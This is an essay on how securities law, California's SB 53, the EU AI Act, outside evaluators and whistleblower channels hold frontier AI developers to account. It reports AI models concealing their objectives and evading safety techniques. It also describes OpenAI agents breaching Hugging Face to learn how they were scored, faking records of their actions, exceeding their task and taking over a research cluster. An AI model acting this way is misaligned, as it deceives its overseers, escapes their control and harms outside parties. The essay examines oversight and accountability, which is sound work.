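Some of Anthropic's warnings are about its own models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlighted its admission that they had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic said its ability to measure whether its models are aligned, meaning whether they pursue the goals their makers intend, "may decline as a result". It also said that its AI model, Claude, writes a large and growing share of its code and does more and more of its research, including safety research, so a model that misbehaved inside the company could undermine that work. Anthropic doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic incident.

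A questioner could use these passages to challenge testimony that conflicts with them. If Amodei told a committee under oath that Anthropic can reliably tell whether its models are safe, a senator could read him the filing's sentence about measurement and ask what had changed. He would probably not say this, since his lawyers will know the filing well.

According to Curi, Anthropic also said the FTC inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. In *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, Stanciuc (2026) quoted a passage in which the company said it expected extra government scrutiny because of its views on safety, which could also bring "political backlash". Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, reported that the company had also described models that escaped testing and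 its legal exposure when AI agents cause harm.

Reporting the escapes was prudent as well as candid. A company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent, over risk warnings that did not mention a privacy flaw it had already found in its Google+ social network. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Anthropic had made its three incidents public in July, so leaving them out would have gained it little. Omitting a known incident that it had never made public would be a much bigger problem.

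Section 11 of the Securities Act gives a company a strong reason to disclose its risks, because investors cannot easily sue over a risk that it described. A witness under oath has the opposite incentive, and his safest answer is usually a short one, because nobody can prosecute him for leaving out something that no one asked about.

### Praise, opinions and promises

A company can list many dangers in a filing while committing to very little. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by a writer who follows AI safety, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic played down the danger and mentioned existential risk only briefly. This seems at odds with the word counts, but he was mostly looking at what the company would commit to. By his account, it would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not adopt other measures to slow AI development unless the whole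 industry did. He also noted its claim that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its own research.

The cover is carefully worded too. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic says that it set up the trust to "help ensure" responsible management, that the trust is "intended to operate" as an independent body, and that it "generally" has its powers over the board. An investor would struggle to prove these statements about the trust false, even if the trustees never did anything.

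Courts dismiss claims over vague praise, reasoning that no sensible investor relies on it. The founders' letter to shareholders calls Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization", and it would be nearly impossible to sue successfully over that phrase.

Statements of opinion get less legal protection than praise. The leading case concerned Omnicare, a supplier of drugs to nursing homes, which said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that an opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it reached the opinion. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having asked a lawyer.

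Suppose an AI company wrote, "We believe our safety testing is adequate," after its testers had told management that it was not. Investors would have a good argument that the sentence misled them. One dissenting engineer would probably not be enough, since the Court said that investors do not expect every relevant fact to support an opinion. Anthropic's sentence that it believes AI companies "must invest in safety and alignment" is even less open to challenge, because it is about what companies ought to do.

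A promise is a false statement only if the company never meant to keep it, so a broken promise seldom helps investors in court. Forecasts are a little riskier for a company in an IPO than later on, because the statute that protects forecasts made with proper warnings does not cover IPOs. Judges still give weight to clear warnings in IPO cases.

One passage that Anthropic added to the October version on 2 November is easier to check. The company's published safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, define a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". According to Rijo, Anthropic wrote that internal estimates and its expectations for future models indicated that it "may imminently meet" that definition. Anthropic may face no consequences if the forecast is wrong. But the sentence also implies that the estimates exist and support the forecast, and investors could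 check that against the estimates. Section 11 applies to the text as it stands when the registration statement takes effect, so companies have a reason to keep correcting it until then.

### Tracing and arbitration

Investors can sue over a false registration statement under Section 11 of the Securities Act only if they bought shares issued under that statement. The Supreme Court held this unanimously in Slack v. Pirani (2023). Slack, the workplace messaging company, went public in 2019 by letting existing holders sell directly on the stock exchange. About 118 million of the shares on sale were registered and 165 million were exempt from registration. Fiyyaz Pirani bought 250,000 shares and sued when the price fell, but he could not show that his were registered.

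Tracing is easier in an ordinary offering like Anthropic's. Insiders usually agree not to sell for some months, and until they sell, nearly every share on the market comes from the offering. Once they sell, the shares mix in brokers' pooled accounts, and later buyers can seldom prove where theirs came from. The claim also expires one year after a buyer should have discovered the falsehood, and no later than three years after the offering, which for Anthropic is November 2029.

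A company might also try to keep investors out of court by requiring them to take their claims to private arbitration. In September 2025 the SEC announced that such a requirement would no longer affect its decision to let a registration statement take effect. These clauses usually rule out class actions, and someone who lost $600 will not hire a lawyer to arbitrate alone. Executives' sworn testimony in arbitration also normally stays confidential.

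The policy may matter less to AI developers than to others. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and many lawyers read a 2025 change to Delaware law as requiring companies to leave at least one of the state's courts open for these claims. Companies incorporated in Texas or Nevada have more freedom to require arbitration. Wherever a company is incorporated, an arbitration clause does not bind the SEC or prosecutors.

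### Cases over false AI claims

The government has already punished false statements to investors about AI. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, neither of which admitted the findings. Delphia paid $225,000 for falsely saying that its AI used clients' data to pick investments. Global Predictions paid $175,000 for calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC relied on the law governing advisers because both firms had misled their clients, not people buying their shares.

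Presto Automation was a listed company that sold restaurants an AI system for taking drive-through orders. The SEC found that the company had claimed the system eliminated human order-taking when most orders needed human help, and that for a time another company owned the technology. The agency settled the case in January 2025 without a fine.

Prosecutors have gone further and charged founders with defrauding investors. In April 2025 the Justice Department charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities and wire fraud, and the SEC also sued him. He had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. According to prosecutors, the automation rate was effectively zero and contractors in the Philippines did the work. Section 11 did not apply because Nate never went public. As in the Theranos case, the charges concerned private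 statements to investors.

The closest precedent for an IPO is Kubient, an advertising technology company that raised more than $33 million in two public stock offerings in 2020. Its chief executive, Paul Roberts, had promoted an AI tool for detecting fake advertising traffic, citing trial results that prosecutors said the company had invented. He pleaded guilty to securities fraud in 2024, and a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

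All five companies were small, and the question in each case was roughly whether the AI did what the company said it did. An investigator can answer that by finding out who or what did the work. It is much harder to determine whether a frontier developer tested a model well enough, and these cases are weak evidence of how the SEC would handle that question.

### One sentence in two places

A hypothetical company claims, "we test every model for dangerous capabilities before release", but it has released one model without any such tests. Its chief executive might make the claim under oath to a Senate committee, or the company might print it in its S-1.

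A company's statement to investors that it tests every model before release is unusually helpful to anyone who wants to sue. "Every" allows no exceptions, and whether the company ran tests before the release date is a question of fact. Its lawyers would still argue about whether tests on an earlier version count.

| Who could act | If the chief executive said it to the committee | If the company printed it in the S-1 |
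|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Must prove that the executive did not believe it; up to five years in prison | Must prove a wilful falsehood; up to five years in prison |
| SEC | Can sue under Rule 10b-5, with proof of scienter | Can also sue over the offering for mere negligence |
| Buyers of the newly issued shares | Can sue under Rule 10b-5, with proof of scienter | Can sue the company under Section 11 without proof of intent |
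| People harmed by the model | No claim under perjury or securities law | No claim under securities law |

Suppose the company sold 100 million shares at $50. A year later a former employee reveals the missing tests, the price falls to $40, and the buyers sue. Section 11 damages start as the price the buyer paid, capped at the offering price, minus the share's value when the suit begins. That is $10 a share, or $1 billion if every buyer still holds their shares. The company can reduce this by proving that something else caused part of the fall. If it shows that $4 of the fall came from a slump in all technology shares, it owes $6 a share, or $600 million.

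Under this formula, somebody who bought one of those shares on the market at $60 lost $20 but can claim no more than the person who paid $50. If the shares had climbed to $100 before the news and dropped to $80 after it, Section 11 would give buyers nothing, because $80 is still above the offering price. Those who paid $100 would have to sue under Rule 10b-5 and prove scienter.

If the chief executive had asked the safety team and been wrongly told that every model had been tested, he would not have committed perjury, and a Rule 10b-5 claim would probably fail too. The company would still owe the $600 million under Section 11 if the sentence was material. It would argue that one untested model was too minor to be material. The investors' best evidence against that would be the fall in price, though fear of regulators and lawsuits might have caused part of it.

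Investors would get much less from the testimony, even if the executive had lied. A perjury conviction would pay them nothing, since any fine goes to the government. They could sue over the hearing under Rule 10b-5 if his answer had reached the market and affected the price of the company's securities, but they would need proof of what he knew. The company would probably also raise the Noerr-Pennington defence because he was speaking to lawmakers.

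But the sentence is unlikely to reach an S-1 in that form. The company's and underwriters' lawyers would ask for proof, and somebody would change the sentence to "we evaluate our most capable models" or remove it. The revised sentence would be true but less informative to investors. Nobody edits a chief executive's answer to a senator, so an executive is more likely to say "every" at a hearing.

These suits also make current shareholders bear part of the cost of compensating buyers, because the company or its insurer pays the damages. Some of those shareholders are the buyers being compensated. Defenders of the suits answer that the threat of liability makes directors and banks check what they sign. That is plausible for revenue figures, but there has been no comparable case to show whether it works for claims about AI safety.

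A person hurt in an attack that the untested model made possible would recover nothing under any of these laws. They would have to sue for negligence or product liability, where the S-1 sentence could be evidence against the company. Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations would not help either, because only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance interests. In a listed company, those shareholders need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth (about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offering price).

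In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objected that the company had written little about the risks to everyone else, and argued that AI needs a second prospectus, for the public. That would fill a gap, but investors can rely on the first one largely because Section 11 lets them sue over it. The public would have little more reason to trust a prospectus it couldn't sue over than a company blog post.

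## Safety reports checked by outsiders

California's attorney general can already sue for a penalty if a large frontier developer misleads the public about catastrophic risk in a safety report, a blog post or an interview, even if nobody swore to the statement. Only the attorney general can bring such a case.

Without putting anyone under oath, a legislature can require a company to publish a document or answer a regulator, and penalise the company if what it writes is false. In 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading answers during its review of the company's purchase of WhatsApp. Facebook had told officials in 2014 that it could not reliably match people's accounts on the two services automatically. The Commission found that Facebook's staff had known at the time that this was possible. It could fine the company for negligence, without proving that any particular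 person had lied.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have heavier duties. OpenAI and Anthropic are both far above that threshold.

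A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Only certain causes count, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

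When the company releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and their results. The report must state to what extent outside evaluators took part, but the company doesn't have to use any.

Californians would have learned little from these public reports about the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to others. For models that stay inside the company, a large developer sends summaries of the catastrophic risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the public has no right to see them.

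Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most kinds of incident count only if somebody has been hurt or a catastrophe has happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

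The Hugging Face breach may fit that exception, since some agents faked records of their own actions during a test of hacking, not of deception. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not the company, as METR found. If the breach does count, the reporting deadline depends on when OpenAI discovered it. Counting from the security alert of 19 July, OpenAI had until 3 August to report it. But OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May.

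Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed a report, because the law exempts these reports from public-records requests. In its August reply to Casar, OpenAI did not name any agency it had told. The state will start publishing anonymised annual summaries in 2027.

### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. A true answer that misleads, like Bronston's about his Swiss bank accounts, could break this law. The law exempts only statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim could break it too.

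The law also requires a large developer to follow its own framework. Investors can rarely sue over a broken promise, but California can seek a penalty if a developer breaks this one. The developer can still weaken the promise by publishing a new framework and giving a reason.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators lowered it from $10 million, added the good-faith exemption and narrowed the definition of an incident. Anthropic's share sale in November was worth about 68,000 times the maximum. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that misleads the public breaks the law without risking the fine.

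A fine that small probably won't deter a lie that helps a company raise billions, but an investigation might, because it could expose internal documents. The ban may also lead company lawyers to tell executives to say less about danger in interviews, since a company can't mislead anyone about a risk it never mentions. Companies still have to publish their safety reports, but they can make them vague.

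The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model so capable at hacking. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It said the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The dispute was about the meaning of OpenAI's own framework, and disputes like this give companies a reason to write their frameworks loosely.

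Casar asked OpenAI how it had classified the models involved in the Hugging Face breach under its framework, who had classified them and when, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test. These questions bear directly on the duty, and OpenAI has not answered them. No court appears to have ordered a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026, and the state's November suit against OpenAI is too recent to have produced a ruling.

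### New York and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's law more closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The state's attorney general will be able to sue over missing reports and false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, will oversee the developers. Congress could still override both states' laws.

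The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and information from a developer, and if the developer intentionally or negligently gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, the fine can reach 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. A reply that left out the logs, like the ones Casar received, could count as incomplete if it answered a formal request.

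The Commission can also order a developer to give it access to a model and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Refusing carries the same maximum fine. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed requires a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. It is less clear whether these duties cover a research model that never went on sale. The Commission does not appear to have fined any AI developer under these rules so far.

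### METR's six days at OpenAI

Neither state requires an outsider to check what a company reports. Evaluators have mostly relied on invitations from companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. On 29 July, eight days after admitting its part in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate how the agents had behaved.

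Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. The company had planned on two days but asked them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The transcripts included the agents' written reasoning, known as chain of thought. The investigators also had a copy of the board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

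They tested whether the data was complete by picking 100 random messages and looking for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, though most transcripts had small gaps.

Three people could not read all this in six days. Some transcripts ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words), so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5% of the attackers. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a lot of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught those mistakes and expected there were others. METR also warned that it could not rule out that the model had lied.

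The investigation found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored. They had seemed to be after the answers, but many had already worked out how to produce them. They wanted to know about the scoring because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the attack could not have raised their scores.

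METR also found that 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and that over 90% of them soon joined in, even though they recognised that it was outside their task. Agents had faked commands or results in about 7% of the transcripts. The fakes investigators found were small, obvious tests, but better ones would have been harder to find.

OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. It defined the period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' later takeover of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The investigators could not run the main model themselves or search OpenAI's systems directly. They also had no mandate to judge OpenAI's security, its handling of the early warnings or its plans to prevent a repeat. The Decoder reported that METR thought a full investigation should also look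 for the cause in the model's training, and could take weeks or months.

Casar and Blumenthal disagreed about the period the investigators could examine, and METR's report partly supports both. The official window was the longer one Casar gave, but virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, which is close to Blumenthal's single week. Kapko reports that Hawley complained the investigators had "limited visibility" into what came before and after the attack. METR's description of its own scope supports his complaint.

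OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions except what the report noted.

In a footnote about their independence, the investigators wrote that they depended on good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They said these concerns "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. Few auditors would admit this, because doing so would put their jobs at risk.

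### OpenAI's account, and what Altman could swear to

OpenAI published its own report on the same day as METR. The investigators had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims. OpenAI's report covers the periods that METR could not examine, beginning on 12 May, when an agent left a note asking others for a missing file.

Some of the most useful facts OpenAI reported are unflattering. It had given its agents 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had also left its monitoring of the agents' reasoning off for these tests. It said its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company tested the claim on an attack it had already studied.

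Neither report includes an account of who knew what. OpenAI wrote that the existence of the message board was "not apparent to the leaders responsible" for its response to the security incident on 5 July, although one of its teams had seen activity on the board in late May. It did not name those leaders or explain why the team's observation had not reached them. OpenAI's statement about its leaders matters a great deal in deciding whether the company was negligent, and no outsider has checked it.

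Altman's testimony could not have replaced METR's investigation. He had no first-hand knowledge of how many agents had joined the attack or what they were trying to learn, so he could only have repeated what his staff believed.

He could have testified about his own part in the decisions, such as whether he approved running the tests with reduced safeguards, when he first heard about the message board, and whether he helped set METR's dates. OpenAI announced in July that its Safety and Security Committee, which makes safety recommendations to the board, was overseeing the review (OpenAI (2026)). Blumenthal asked when the committee had learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations. A director or executive could answer both questions from memory or the minutes.

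### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic went further in October by giving a team from METR access similar to that of its own employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help attackers and some, such as details of its training, is commercially valuable. Outsiders who can see the evidence can report what they conclude from it. The company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

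Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). It cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. The right to publish without a veto was new. Under older terms, Anthropic could have blocked all of METR's review of its August report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*), though it removed nothing.

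The first results came on 5 November, after METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. METR took free computing credits but no payment. It estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

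METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers move faster. As a result, readers could not check much of the reasoning. The agreement let METR disclose the removal and say which conclusions depended on the hidden evidence. This is better than removing evidence without telling readers, but the public still has to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

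METR could compare Anthropic's public risk report with the private version. In the public report, from August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and called it plausible that it had passed two overall. Brinsa also wrote that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

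"Not yet by a factor of two" is true of 1.97, so it would not be perjury even if somebody had sworn to it. SB 53's ban on misleading statements might cover it, but Anthropic would have a good defence, because it thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Three days before METR published the review, Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that it might "imminently" meet a threshold for AI-driven progress. If the two thresholds are the same, investors who read only the S-1 did not learn that it might already have been crossed.

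OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. Before publication, OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay might protect customers while engineers fix a security flaw, but it could also hide bad news until after a product launch or a share sale.

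### How far this is from an audit

Amodei had announced the plan in September with a comparison to banking, where government supervisors work alongside the staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) found the suggestion that METR's presence would be a meaningful check suspicious enough to look like an attempt to evade oversight. Gyges argued that METR has too few people, that some of them have close social ties to AI company staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Banks, by contrast, cannot remove their government supervisors. Gyges thought METR might have to step aside if the independence rules for accountants applied to it.

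Companies and politicians increasingly call these evaluations audits. In finance, an audit of a listed company is a check against published rules by a firm that the law requires to be independent and that others can punish for doing the audit badly.

| Point | Audit of a listed company's accounts | Evaluation of a frontier developer in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Published accounting rules, and separate standards for how to audit | No common pass mark; evaluators and companies agree the questions |
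| Access | The auditor decides what evidence it needs, and misleading it is illegal | The company decides, and can end the arrangement |
| Independence | Legal limits on shareholdings, family ties and other work for the client | The evaluator's own policies and the contract |
| Payment | The client pays | METR accepts free computing credits but no fee |
| The published result | The auditor's opinion appears in full | The company can remove confidential information |
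| Liability | Investors can sue the auditor | No special liability for a careless report |
| Overseer | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects firms and can fine or ban them | None |

The row on access is probably the most important. If a company withholds evidence that its auditor needs, the auditor cannot give a clean opinion, and the SEC will generally not accept the accounts without one. The company then has trouble selling shares. When OpenAI excluded the period after 13 July from METR's review, METR could only tell its readers about the exclusion. No law made OpenAI's right to release a model depend on METR's review.

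Evaluators also lack a standard to audit against. An accountant can conclude that a company recorded its revenue wrongly because the rules say when to record it. An evaluator who finds that agents escaped in 3% of tests has no similar rule for judging whether 3% is acceptable. The developer's own framework is the nearest substitute, and California can penalise a company for breaking it. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

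METR has a better payment arrangement than accounting firms, which depend on fees from the companies they check. Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's fraudulent accounts, earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000. But METR depends on invitations, and its footnote about relationships suggests that this can have a similar effect. Calling METR's work an audit gives the public too much confidence in it. Without that work, though, outsiders would have had only OpenAI's version of the attack.

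### Putting the report's makers under oath

Testimony would add most to these reports if it came after them. Investigators could draw questions from a published report, as the Senate's Backpage inquiry did from company records, and ask the people who did the work.

An evaluator is a useful witness because its contract limits what it can publish, but a subpoena can generally require it to answer despite a confidentiality agreement. A committee could ask METR's investigators which data they requested and did not receive, what Anthropic removed, and which judgment calls they would have made differently if they had no relationship with OpenAI to protect. Painter's appearance at Hawley's hearing in September was a first step. The committee would still have to decide how much of the redacted evidence to hear in private, since some of it may help attackers or competitors.

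The company's witness should be whoever prepared the evidence. OpenAI assured the investigators that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no sign that this was untrue, but nobody swore to it. The employee who assembled the data could do so. A security manager could testify about which people knew of the message board before 5 July and whom they told, which OpenAI's report left unanswered. The messages from late May would confirm or contradict that testimony.

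Testimony can also help get a report's findings into evidence in a lawsuit. METR's report is hearsay if a plaintiff offers it against OpenAI to prove what the agents did, because METR doesn't speak for the company. A plaintiff could argue that OpenAI adopted the findings by directing members of Congress to them, but pointing to a report doesn't clearly mean agreeing with it. Calling one of the investigators to testify would be safer, because the investigator could describe the method and face cross-examination about the mistakes made by the AI agents that did most of the reading.

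A company may stop inviting outside reviewers if it expects them to testify against it, as METR's footnote warns. Blumenthal's proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make independent audits mandatory. American law already does something similar after plane crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena records and question witnesses under oath whether or not an airline cooperates, but plaintiffs cannot use its conclusions about the cause in a suit for damages. Airlines therefore have less to fear from its report, and injured passengers have to prove their case with other evidence.

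Even a mandatory audit would depend on records that people can understand. METR worked out the motive for the attack by reading the agents' reasoning. OpenAI disclosed in September that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, was "less monitorable", and safety researchers warned that its technical changes could make this kind of investigation harder to repeat, according to Blumenthal. If so, the next investigators may be unable to explain why the agents acted as they did, even with the right to see everything.

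## Whistleblower channels

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly in testing. The executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Casar and 19 other House Democrats described this exchange in a letter to Altman on 29 October 2026, citing *The New York Times*. OpenAI's August reply to Casar had not mentioned the warnings, and METR had no mandate to investigate how the company handled them.

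Altman may never have heard about this exchange, and even if he had, he would have had no reason to raise it unless asked. An employee who was there can tell a committee that the warning exists, who received it and whether anyone wrote it down. The committee can then subpoena the document and ask Altman when he first saw it. For this to work, the employee does not need to be under oath or know anything else about the breach.

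Insiders can also identify what a company has omitted. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is close to the number Casar had asked for in August and not received. Someone who worked on those incidents could tell the state which ones the company did not describe.

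A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to an authority, the company's own channels or the public. Murati was not acting as one when she described the safety review, because Musk's lawyers had compelled her deposition. People who come forward voluntarily have to choose where to report, and their legal protection depends heavily on that choice.

### Where an insider can go

The SEC runs the most generous programme, which Congress created in 2010. If a tip leads to a case with more than $1 million in sanctions, the person who sent it receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected. If a developer paid $50 million for lying to investors about its safety tests, the employee who reported it could receive between $5 million and $15 million. The largest award so far, in 2023, was nearly $279 million. Tipsters can stay anonymous if they use a lawyer. If a company punishes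 an employee for going to the SEC, the employee can sue for reinstatement and double back pay. This protection covers only employees who went to the SEC before the company punished them. In Digital Realty Trust v. Somers (2018), the Supreme Court refused it to a man who had complained only to his managers before his employer dismissed him.

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. A company can break the rule even if it is private and has not actually silenced anyone. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing staff give up their right to whistleblower awards.

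Employees of listed companies have further protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if they report suspected fraud to a manager, a federal agency or a member of Congress. Anthropic's staff gained this protection with the company's share sale in November 2026. OpenAI's staff probably won't have it until their company lists.

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, or from making them sign agreements not to report it. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone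 who reports through it, and tell their directors about reports every quarter. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who found the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected lawbreaking.

The European Union's 2019 directive on whistleblowers protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. A company that dismisses someone who made a report has to prove that it had another reason. The European AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. A researcher in San Francisco can use the channel, but the directive's rule on dismissal will do little to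 protect someone with a Californian employment contract.

Employees may tell a member of Congress almost anything, but no general federal law stops a private employer from firing them for it. Sarbanes-Oxley offers some protection if they report fraud at a listed company. Some potential witnesses ask a committee to subpoena them, because a confidentiality agreement is a weak defense for defying a subpoena. Congress can also protect the documents it receives, as the tobacco company Brown & Williamson found when it tried to recover its papers from Representative Henry Waxman.

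Whistleblowers who go to the press often get the quickest results but have the least legal protection. American law gives private-sector employees almost no protection when they hand documents to a journalist, though many states let the journalist refuse to name the source. In the EU, someone who goes public can be protected if an official report led to no timely action or if the public is in imminent danger.

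### When the danger breaks no law

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described alarm among members of Congress later that week.

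Coxon's complaint was about speed and priorities. Racing to build superintelligence is legal, so the SEC would have nothing to investigate unless a company had misled investors about it. California's general whistleblower law would not help either, because it covers only suspected violations of the law. SB 53 does cover a catastrophic danger even where no law forbids the conduct, but a warning about the whole industry is probably not "specific" enough to qualify, and X is not one of the channels the law lists for employee reports.

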